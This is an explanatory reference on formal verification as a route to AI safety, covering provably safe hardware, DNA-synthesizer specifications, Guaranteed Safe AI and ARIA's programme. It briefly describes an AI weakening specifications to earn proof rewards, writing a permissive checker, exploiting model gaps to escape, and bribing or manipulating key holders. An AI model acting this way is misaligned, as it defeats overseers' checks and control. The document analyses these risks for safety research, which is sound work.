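More checkers don't help if the statement is wrong. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The obvious formal version requires primes p and q with p + q = n for each even n. The misleading version in effect requires p + q − n = 0. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 meet the requirement for every even n from 6 upwards. All six checkers accepted the proof, although 6 was the only one of the 999,998 even numbers tested that equals 3 + 3.

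A careful reader who knows how Lean subtracts would spot this, and human review of the statement is the most direct remedy. It works well for the two-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis but much less well for the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs. AI review saves time but misses errors. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges overlooked a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. They also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement. A person should therefore settle the specification before the agent starts the proof, as Google DeepMind did for Signal.

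Examples catch many mistakes with little effort. Trying n = 20 exposes the false Goldbach statement, and Post2Exe automates this kind of test for programs. A single example can also show that a precondition can be satisfied. But examples only reveal errors in the cases someone thought to include.

A reviewer can also write some bad programs and prove that the specification excludes each of them. For sorting, one such program always returns an empty list, and the input [1] is enough to show that it violates the rearrangement condition. The specification is too weak if it allows any of these programs, and even if it excludes them all, it may still allow a bad program that nobody thought of.

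For some tasks, one proof can exclude every wrong output. The reviewer proves that the specification never allows two different outputs for the same input:

if y and z both meet the specification for input x, then y = z.

A specification for sorting whole numbers can allow only one output for each input. If a program that people already trust provably meets such a specification, any other program that meets it must give the same outputs. Running time, memory and leaks still need separate requirements. The method also only suits tasks with a single right answer. A rule about what a DNA synthesizer may make, or what an AI agent may buy, has to allow many different outcomes, so the people writing it have to rely on examples, lists of known bad cases and careful reading.

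## The 2023 proposal for hardware that runs only proven code

In 2023, Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher who founded Beneficial AI Research, proposed hardware that enforces rules written by people. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, would run a program only if it came with a proof that it complied with the rules. Drones and laboratory equipment would likewise need a proof of compliance before acting. Rules for DNA synthesizers and AI agents are hard to write, but Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write them anyway. They argue that this approach is probably the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any thinking that people can.

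### From proof-carrying code to provable contracts

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | Hardware, software or a social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification | Any of the examples below |
| Proof-carrying code | Software that can output, on demand, a proof that it meets a specification | A program that proves it never contacts the internet |
| Provably compliant hardware | Hardware that provably meets a specification | A lock that opens only for the right key, or a GPU that refuses unproven code |
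| Provable contract | Secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that it meets a specification | A drone controller that checks each flight |
| Provable meta-contract | Secure hardware that controls how people create and change other provable contracts | A voting rule for amendments |

A provable contract includes both a specification and the secure hardware that enforces it, whereas in verification generally a contract is just the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro generalised the idea from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that move cryptocurrency when certain conditions hold.

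They illustrate the whole system with a terrorist group that wants to release a virus. The group needs an AI to design the virus, GPUs to run that AI, a machine to make the DNA and drones to spread the result. In the proposed world, each of these would demand its own proof of safety, so the group would have to get past every check. (Whether anyone could write such a proof about DNA is a separate dispute.)

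### Who does the work

The path to that world has three steps:

1. AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI turns them into proof-carrying code.
3. A global industry standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to run only code that proves its compliance, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing the code into four tasks. Machine learning discovers the algorithm. It already beats hand-written programs at problems such as translation, but what it learns stays inside a neural network. People write the specification, and AI helps them find gaps. AI then writes the code and the proof. The finished programs would mostly be ordinary software, because the inner workings of large neural networks look too messy to verify.

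Under the proposal, AI may not write the proof checker, because an AI that supplied both the proof and the checker could supply a checker that accepts anything. By 2026, researchers had relaxed this rule. AI agents built several verified checkers, and Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The precaution still works if an AI-written checker must come with a proof of its correctness that an existing, trusted checker accepts. Neither version of the rule protects against honest mistakes, such as the Lean bug behind the Collatz "disproof".

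### A drug regulator built into the chip

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their policy to the approval of medicines. A drug company has to satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a new drug, and an AI developer would have to prove that a potentially harmful system meets standards agreed by society. Unlike drug approval, the policy would rely on hardware for enforcement. The law would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it doesn't run code without a proof of compliance, so there would be no need to catch and fine a developer who skipped the proof. The same would apply to someone who downloaded an open model and removed its safeguards.

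They would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

The comparison with medicines is loose, because drug regulators accept statistical evidence from trials and approve drugs with known side effects. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given three months after the paper, Tegmark (2023) wanted proof that harm is impossible under the laws of physics, rather than evidence that would persuade a judge. But the policy he recommended in the talk was milder. It would outlaw AGI that has no quantitative safety bounds, just as the law forbids selling a drug when nobody knows how often it harms people. A developer could meet that standard with a convincing estimate that the risk is small, without proving that there is none.

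### The "only path" argument

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that no other approach will do starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1930. It goes roughly as follows:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. (A model here is any mathematical structure in which the axioms hold.)
2. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states.
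3. So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
4. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
5. So people need technology for which a safety proof exists.

The conclusion in step 3 is correct for a finite system that the axioms describe completely, but it depends mainly on the system being finite. For an infinite system, the completeness theorem is not enough. For example, a program with unlimited memory could search for a contradiction in ordinary set theory and do something unsafe if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, the program will always be safe, but set theory cannot prove this because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove its own consistency. The completeness theorem then implies only that the search succeeds in some other model of the axioms, which contains extra "numbers" larger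 than all the ordinary ones, and the search succeeds only after one of these extra numbers of steps, which no real computer could reach.

For a finite system, the proof can be a list of every state it can reach. Suppose the heater starts at 20 degrees and repeats "if t ≤ 95 then t := t + 5". The variable t can take the values 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 100, where it stays. Listing these 17 values proves that t never exceeds the 100-degree limit, without requiring insight or any of Gödel's theorems.

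The list can be far too long to write, even for a device with a few dozen bytes of memory. An invariant such as t ≤ 100 can replace it, but some systems may not have a short one. If the complexity classes NP and PSPACE differ, as most theorists believe, then some safe machines have no reasonably short proof in any system that a computer can check efficiently. When engineers fail to prove that a device is safe, Step 3 therefore does not show whether the device is unsafe, they missed a proof, or the shortest proof is too long to fit on any disk.

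The theorem also concerns the model of the device. Earlier cases showed that a device can fail despite a valid proof, because its memory flips bits or its temperature probe comes loose. A device can also behave safely even though its model contains a violation. Suppose a bug in the heater's code lets the temperature pass 100 degrees in a model of the code, but an engineer has fitted a thermal fuse that cuts the power at 98. The fuse keeps the real tank from passing 100 degrees.

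Step 4 has a different problem: a violation can exist even if no attacker could find it in practice. Suppose a laboratory door opens only to a single random 256-bit key, and the property to prove is that nobody can open it without having been given the key. The property is false, because someone could type the right key by luck, so by step 3 it has no proof. But an attacker who tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 2 × 10⁵¹ years on average, and greater intelligence would not help them guess a random key.

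Cryptographers deal with this by proving a weaker claim, that an attacker with limited computing power has only a tiny chance of success. These proofs usually assume that some mathematical problem is as hard as it seems. Digital signatures, which secure hardware relies on, have guarantees of this kind. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend cryptography as the pattern for proofs about hardware, so they can't require every safety property to hold absolutely.

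A more modest argument holds up. In a finite model, a component either meets its specification or fails on some input, and when there are too many inputs to try, passing tests doesn't settle which. AI has made searching for these failures much easier, as the run of bugs in proof checkers showed. Relying on an unproved lock, kernel or checker therefore becomes riskier as attackers improve, and it makes sense to prove the components they would attack first. This doesn't show that every system without a proof will fail, or that other ways of making AI safe are useless.

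### Omohundro's earlier version

Omohundro was more cautious about physical devices in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), ten years before the joint paper. He wrote, "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on", and warned that an AI that wanted to escape its constraints would look for conditions that the model described badly. Researchers had recently demonstrated such a gap between model and device with two virtual machines that ran on the same computer and were supposed to be separate. One could extract the other's decryption key by observing the processor's instruction cache.

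Omohundro also wrote that mathematics can constrain a purely digital system exactly but a physical one only with some probability, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit. Engineers can make such errors rare by adding redundancy. The early Univac I computer, for example, had two arithmetic units and compared their results. But error rates measured under normal conditions may not hold when an adversary creates abnormal ones.

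Omohundro's first constraints were simple: an AI should run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down under specified conditions, and limit its self-improvement so that the other constraints stay in force. Omohundro wanted both a proof that the AI would obey these constraints and an AI whose goals made it want to obey them. The 2023 paper describes alignment, the effort to give AI suitable goals, as valuable, but stresses that a proof can be checked regardless of the goals of the AI that wrote it. The earlier position is easier to defend because, if the model that a proof relies on has gaps, it matters a great deal whether the AI is looking for them.

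### The case for the proposal

Still, the check has the advantage of not depending on the AI's motives. An AI can deceive a human supervisor but not a correct checker. In *Regulating AGI*, a later essay, Omohundro argues that people should define the rules in advance and leave the checking to machines, because people who must approve an AI's actions are too slow and become targets for manipulation, bribery and blackmail. Google DeepMind's work on Signal already follows this pattern.

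However, the guarantee covers only what the specification forbids. The AI still chooses among the permitted actions, and its motives affect that choice. An AI that provably cannot leave its data centre may still be able to persuade an employee to do something unwise.

Engineers can design new systems with verification in mind, so the proposal's supporters don't need to verify software in general. This is a good answer to the complaint that real software is too complicated to verify. Omohundro describes the aim as designing systems so that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break specified safety criteria. The seL4 developers took a similar approach when they kept their kernel small enough to verify.

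Some useful specifications are short, too. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest programs that expire on a fixed date, chips that work only in certain places, and GPUs that stop without a steady supply of digital tokens. None of these requires a definition of harm. (Engineers have since worked out designs for several such controls on AI chips.)

Provable contracts could also help rivals make agreements. Suppose two companies would each limit the size of their AI training runs if they were sure the other was doing the same. A contract built into both companies' hardware could allow a larger run only if both agreed. In a comment on *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post written with Ben Goldhaber, Omohundro argues that fairly simple provable hardware could solve many social dilemmas by placing joint constraints on several parties. This seems right when the hardware can observe whether a promise is kept, but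 the companies would still need some way to know that neither had a second data centre outside the contract.

### The chips already in use

A rule for new GPUs does not affect the ones people already own. Omohundro concedes in a later essay that people with free access to untracked computers can run and modify any AI model they like. But Omohundro adds that most harm comes from what a model does in the world, so checks can be applied to those actions instead. For instance, drone makers could refuse control by an AI of unknown origin, and social media sites could refuse its posts.

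That would make the proposal less dependent on controlling every chip, but it would require many more enforcement points, because every dangerous device and every important online service would need a check. A country or company that opted out could still sell devices without the check, and a determined group could build them.

Even a new device with a proof needs inspection. *Provably Safe Systems* gives the example of a chip with a hidden capacitor that charges when a rare instruction runs, and eventually opens a backdoor. A proof about the published design would not reveal the capacitor. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the wider research programme, asks how the buyer of a proven DNA synthesizer could know that the machine in the room is the one the proof describes. It concludes that this would take intensive and continuous physical inspection, which AI companies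 would be unlikely to accept and which would create security risks of its own. Tegmark and Omohundro propose protecting manufacturing and supply chains and designing hardware that is easier to inspect. Both measures cost money, and Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, but they don't estimate what the system would cost.

The first step of their path is also hard to reconcile with the third. Training a neural network means running it repeatedly before anyone has extracted its knowledge into verified code. A GPU that ran only programs proven safe in every respect could not be used to train the network. The standard could instead require a proof about the surrounding software, for example that nothing leaves the training system except through a checked channel. But that would return the approach to isolation, and the container would hold a network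 that nobody had been able to verify.

Competition makes universal adoption harder. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of the software-testing tool Hypothesis, supports verified software but argues that it probably won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If it doesn't, anyone who ignores the standard gains an advantage. The talk adds that people could easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next action and sending the answer to a robot. Provably compliant robots could block this, but ordinary ones would not.

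In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro accepted that an AI might need to be at least as capable as AGI before it could turn all its knowledge into code, and that this might be too late. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* extends this worry about timing to the whole approach. The worry has mostly gone away for proofs about ordinary software, since AI systems wrote proofs about large existing libraries in 2026. It still applies to extracting knowledge from neural networks and to modelling the physical world.

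### Who controls the meta-contracts

Someone must be able to correct a bad rule, and deciding who may be harder than building the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using meta-contracts for this. One might set out a voting procedure for updates, and another might require every contract to obey local law. They suggest that the highest meta-contract might encode basic human values. No other contract would govern that one, so whoever wrote it would have extraordinary influence, and a mistake in it would affect every contract below it.

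Suppose seven national regulators each hold a cryptographic key, and GPUs accept a new rule only if five of them sign it. A proof can show that four signatures are never enough, but not that the five regulators who signed did so freely. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the small groups of people who control dangerous technology, and the regulators would be such a group. If three regulators lose their keys or refuse to cooperate, nobody can change the rule, even to fix an obvious error.

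Ordinary law leaves more room for correction than a provable contract, which enforces its terms as written. A judge can see that a rule has an absurd result in a case its drafters never imagined. In a later essay, Omohundro accepts that provable contracts will have to fit into the legal system, and suggests that standards bodies such as NIST in the US could write shared contracts for security and correctness. These are easier cases because engineers broadly agree on what counts as a flaw such as a buffer overflow.

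The same controls could concentrate power. In one of the paper's examples, GPUs need tokens that expire after a short time, so whoever issues the tokens can shut down every AI system that depends on them. That would be very useful against an AI that had escaped control, but equally useful against a competitor, a newspaper or an opposition party. Tegmark and Omohundro write that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government, and they list governance among the unsolved problems. But their proposal would make such capture more dangerous, because a government that controlled the top meta-contract would decide what every powerful chip could run. Dividing the keys among rival countries would make it harder for one of them to abuse the system, but would also make deadlock more likely.

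### What the authors have done since

In May 2024 both joined a larger group that broadened the idea. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Goldhaber and Omohundro write in *Provably Safe AI* that this framework includes the 2023 proposal and related strategies.

Tegmark has since worked mainly on software verification. His group's DafnyBench tested whether language models could supply the hints that Dafny needs to verify more than 750 existing programs. FQxI's *Open-Source Tool Using AI to Check Code from Max Tegmark and colleagues* (2024) gives the best success rate as 68%. In a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported 96%, apparently the combined score of all the models in the vericoding benchmark. He also restated the plan in stronger terms, saying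 that people should use their most powerful neural networks to produce verified software and should not deploy the networks themselves.

The largest practical project is Signal Shot, an attempt to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its code in Lean. Signal, the Lean developers and the Beneficial AI Foundation, with which Tegmark works, announced it on 21 April 2026 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). The day before, Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, described a division of labour close to the 2023 paper's, in which people write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them. People also review the proofs for readability and ease of maintenance. The project starts by verifying the abstract protocol and individual functions separately, then tries to connect the two. Its public database, VeriLib, shows which functions have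 specifications and proofs, and lists every axiom and unfinished proof that a result depends on. Developers can check it before they use a library, but phones don't require an entry there before they run an app.

In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced Google DeepMind's own Signal proofs in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*. The verified program is a test harness for one-to-one sessions and messages. It does not include all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

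## A DNA synthesis machine that demands a proof of safety

A DNA synthesizer takes a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical units of DNA, and joins the units in that order. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that run large machines, and some own a benchtop model. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that none of these machines should run without a proof of safety. They did not state the theorem to be proved, and whether the idea is practical depends almost entirely on which theorem they meant.

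### Three candidate specifications

Write s for the sequence that someone has ordered. The machine's specification could be any of these:

- The signature rule: the machine makes s only if it has a valid signature on s from an approved screening service.
- The list rule: the machine makes s only if no stretch of s matches an entry on a fixed list of forbidden sequences.
- The harm rule: the machine makes s only if the product will not harm anyone.

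Engineers could prove the signature rule today. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can feasibly compute, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The proof would show that the control software cannot reach the instruction that starts the pumps without first completing a successful signature check. The packet-filter proofs similarly showed that a program never reaches a forbidden memory access.

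Such a proof contains no biological analysis of the sequence, so a careless service's signature is as valid as a careful one's, and so is a signature made with a stolen key. If the signature covers only the sequence, an approval for one licensed vaccine laboratory would work in every machine in the world. The signed message should therefore also name the customer and the machine, and give an expiry date.

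The list rule is almost as easy to state:

for every entry e on the list and every position i, the letters of s from position i onwards do not begin with e.

If the list of banned sequences contains GATTACA, the machine refuses CCGATTACAG, because its third to ninth letters match. A short program can do this comparison, and proving that program correct is routine. Dalrymple and colleagues count DNA synthesizers "that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy early targets for formal methods. But under this rule the machine can still make dangerous sequences that nobody has listed. Comparing sequences by similarity helps, though the proof then shows only that the program calculates the similarity score correctly, and biologists still have to judge whether a high score means danger.

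The harm rule is the one people care about, but nobody can state it properly yet. A strand of DNA does little by itself, so the theorem would have to cover what someone does with it, which people are exposed and for how long. Dalrymple and colleagues include an ambitious version among their examples, a machine that would reject any sequence that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accept those that could benefit health. The second requirement is needed because a machine that never makes anything would satisfy the first. An AI agent would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious bound.

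They concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing tool Hypothesis, estimated in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists still do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

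Omohundro answered this in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Omohundro wrote that the 2023 paper assumed a whitelist of safe sequences, drawn up by a biosafety board for instance, and that the machine would only have to refuse everything else. The paper had not proposed a system for working out which sequences are safe. Critics could easily have missed this, because the paper also describes design software that would refuse to produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", which sounds a lot like the harm rule.

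A whitelist is safer than a list of forbidden sequences because leaving out a harmless sequence only delays a researcher, whereas a gap in a forbidden list lets a dangerous order through. But there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of 100 letters, and a lot of research consists of making ones that nobody has made before, so laboratories would keep asking the board to approve new sequences. In practice, the whitelist would turn into the signature rule, with a committee holding the key.

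### Screening in 2026

Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, looking for similar as well as identical stretches. Specialists review the matches, and the supplier checks who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for them.

Legal duties vary by country. Screening began largely as a voluntary practice among the bigger suppliers, and governments have relied heavily on guidance and conditions on research funding. The 2024 US framework applied to purchases made with federal research funds, and a presidential order in May 2025 called for revising it. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. No treaty requires every supplier, or every owner of a benchtop machine, to screen. Researchers have also found that some redesigned sequences of concern could pass the screening software then in use.

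A proof would not have fixed that software, because the weakness was in what the databases and similarity scores could recognise. Proof is more useful for benchtop machines, because no supplier sees the order. A machine that provably follows the signature rule sends each order to an outside screener, even if its owner wants to skip that step.

The owner could still open the case and drive the pumps directly. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and, for some devices, a mechanism that then destroys any dangerous chemicals or biological materials inside. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger this mechanism on purpose to disable the device.

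### Why a proof about the body is so hard

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification mainly attacks the harm rule and others like it. Dickson starts with the gap between a model and the world. Engineers formally verified that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor broke. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in a Mars mission.

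Dickson next objects that the human body is far too complex to simulate. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease can take years to develop.

Dickson adds that even a perfect simulator would need detailed data about its starting state. When scientists at Google mapped roughly a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

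Dickson therefore expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods. Weaker guarantees would also be little comfort for DNA synthesis, since few people would want a machine proven only to make a dangerous pathogen no more than 1% of the time.

A commenter on the essay, who supports proof-carrying code, offered a comparison from software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server, the programmer would need the code of every server the program might contact. Forbidding the program to contact anything would avoid this problem but make the program useless for most purposes.

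The motor property, like the synthesizer's signature rule, concerns what the program itself does, while the database property and the harm rule concern how the rest of the world responds. The commenter points out that the database is the easy case, because someone could in principle obtain the server's code and reproduce its behaviour exactly. The harm rule is harder because it depends on how the human immune system responds, and nobody has source code for that.

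### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a general architecture for proofs about physical effects, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically what could happen as a result of each output of the AI system;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the output meets the specification according to the model.

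The AI system proposes an action, which goes ahead only if the verifier approves it. People need to understand the world model, but not the neural network that made the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building a world model by the safety each would provide. A simulator that nobody can interpret is near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics rank higher still.

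Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, since someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. The defenders reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets other people inspect them. That is an advantage, but the assumptions may still be false.

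### A model can be vague without being wrong

Ammann, who helped write the original paper, has a stronger reply to Dickson. The model has to include everything that could happen, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what will, and it may include things that couldn't happen. This is called a sound over-approximation. If such a model contains no harmful outcomes, then no harmful outcome can happen in reality.

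The heater from the start of this reference shows how this works. Its original proof assumed that a pulse warms the tank by exactly five degrees and that the temperature probe is exact. Suppose engineers replace these assumptions with ranges: the probe is off by at most 2 degrees, and a pulse warms the tank by between 3 and 10 degrees, depending on how full it is. If the probe reads r, the true temperature is at most r + 2 before a pulse and at most r + 12 after it. The controller may therefore fire whenever

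r + 12 ≤ 100, which means r ≤ 88.

This rule keeps the tank at or below 100 degrees even if no one knows how full it is. But the controller no longer fires at readings from 89 to 95, where firing would have been harmless with a full tank and an accurate probe. A wider range is easier to justify but makes the device less useful.

The ranges may themselves be wrong, for instance if the probe comes loose. Dalrymple and colleagues handle this with a probability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least

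(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The limit ε has to hold at each step, whatever happened in the earlier ones. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is at least 99% for 10 pulses, about 90% for 100, and about 37% for 1,000. These are lower limits, so the real heater may do much better, but Dickson is right that guarantees of this kind get weak over long periods.

Ammann answers that short guarantees can still be useful because operators can renew them. For the heater, an engineer could inspect the probe every ten pulses and get a new 99% guarantee for the next ten. If a renewal fails, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

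### Monitors and backup controllers

While running, a system can also check for signs that its model is wrong. In the heater's model, two pulses warm the tank by at least 6 degrees. Even if the probe reads 2 degrees too high before the pulses and 2 degrees too low after them, the reading should rise by at least 2 degrees. If it hasn't moved, one of the assumptions must be false, and a monitor can cut the power.

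Cutting the power is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should switch off the controller of a moving car, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Ammann describes a design with two controllers, a clever one that nobody fully trusts and a simple, conservative one. Before each step, the verifier checks only that the simple controller could still recover afterwards. If it predicts that the clever controller's next step would make recovery impossible, the simple one takes over. The verifier only has to look a few steps ahead, so nobody has to prove that the clever controller is safe over its whole life.

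For the heater, the simple controller switches the element off. Suppose a hot element can warm the tank by another 3 degrees after it loses power. The clever controller may then switch the element on only at readings of 85 or below, to leave room for this extra heating.

Ammann also points to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber hitting the ball, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody proved a limit on its error, but a monitor could compare the real ball with the predicted one and switch to a backup when they diverge.

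Monitors have limits too. If a loose probe reads far too low, a single pulse can take the tank past 100 before the monitor can detect a problem. Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because a guarantee that depends on measured assumptions is more useful if something checks them. But Hatfield-Dodds is right that "guaranteed" suggests more certainty than such a system can offer.

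### How far the replies reach in biology

Ammann applies sound over-approximation to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann argues, it is enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. This avoids the impossible simulation needed to predict, for example, how often a patient will cough. Each comparison concerns a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. A virus with 10 proteins and a body with 5,000 kinds of surface protein would need 50,000 comparisons, which is much more manageable than simulating 36 trillion cells.

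This answers Dickson's claim that only a simulation of the whole body would do. It doesn't yet provide a proof, because a proof requires that the comparisons never miss a pair that lets the virus in. Even a prediction program that has been right in every test so far does not meet that standard. Proteins can also act in groups, so checking pairs might not be enough. And the test covers only one kind of harm. A toxin can hurt someone without infecting them, and a crop disease can cause a famine.

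The test would also reject too much. Ammann accepts that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that many useful medicines bind to the same surface proteins. The proposed solution is to stockpile antibodies that can neutralise each suspicious protein, refuse only the sequences for which no antibody works, and monitor the environment for the rest. Ammann says this is too hard for current capabilities. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. They plainly are feasible for the heater, but for the effects of arbitrary DNA on people, the only sound approximation available today would probably reject nearly everything unfamiliar, much as the whitelist would.

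Probabilistic bounds have a different weakness here. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ needs a value for ε, and for a heater, engineers can get one from maintenance records. But if a screening program wrongly approves one in a million ordinary orders, that rate is little help in predicting how often an attacker will get past it, because an attacker may look for the orders that the program gets wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same objection to relying on tests of AI systems, and it applies equally to a world model whose error rate comes from tests.

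Backup controllers help least of all, because they work only if the system has a safe state to return to. A power grid has several such states, but a synthesizer has one only while the DNA is still in the machine. The synthesizer could hold each product until a person has reviewed the order, but no controller can recall a pathogen after someone has released it.

Ammann describes a narrower scope for Guaranteed Safe AI than the DNA example suggests. Ammann thinks it suits fields that scientists understand well and where small errors do not grow chaotically, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann does not think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. By that standard, the signature and list rules are good candidates for proof, but the harm rule is not, at least until biologists can put reliable limits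 on what an unfamiliar sequence might do. A synthesizer that provably refuses unsigned orders would still be useful, but its safety would depend on the people and software that decide what to sign.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers".

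In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA dropped a central part of the plan, which was to select a team to develop specialised AI systems for the gatekeeper workflow. It moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no team would win the funding.

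Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, now programme director, published a new plan in May 2026. A second reason for the change, Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The tools have to cover much more than ordinary software, so Ammann wants a common mathematical language for systems that mix computer code, continuous physical processes, chance and neural networks. A specification in this language might cap the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The models and proofs would go into a database that many AI agents could edit at once, and the database could reject any change without a valid proof. Other teams are working on how people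 can audit the specifications and how the public can help decide which risks are acceptable, which for a DNA synthesizer would mean agreeing on a maximum probability of harm.

By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the funding for tools but not all the funding for applications. Ammann presents the common language and the database as goals, so the programme's main results by then were research and groundwork. In 2025 Hatfield-Dodds had called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. One defender replied that the criticism was unfair because the original paper was less than a year old.

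As of November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send messages over the internet that once travelled on dedicated wires, and the firewall would protect those connections. Proofs about a firewall are much easier than proofs about DNA, because a firewall's specification mostly concerns which messages may pass, and engineers can describe a message exactly. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

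## Proofs about neural networks

ARIA's planned gatekeepers would check what an AI system proposes without examining the neural network that proposed it. Researchers have also tried to prove properties of the network itself, which is in some ways simpler than a kernel. To produce one output, it applies a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions to its input and its weights, the numbers set by training. It has no pointers or helper functions, and proofs about it don't require loop invariants. Proofs are still difficult because a network can have billions of weights, none of them chosen by a person, and few of the properties people want from it have a formal definition.

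### Robustness and interval bounds

One property that does have a definition is robustness. An image classifier may change its answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. A network f is robust at an input x, within distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose entries each differ from those of x by at most ε.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and let ε be 0.1. It computes

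h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and then y = h − x₁,

where ReLU, a function in many networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose y is the score of the wrong answer minus the score of the right one. The network is then robust at this input if y stays negative for every x₁ in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6].

The simplest proof carries a lower and an upper bound through each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so h lies in [0.3, 0.7]. Subtracting x₁ from h gives y, which is at least 0.3 − 1.1 = −0.8 and at most 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. This proves that y is always negative.

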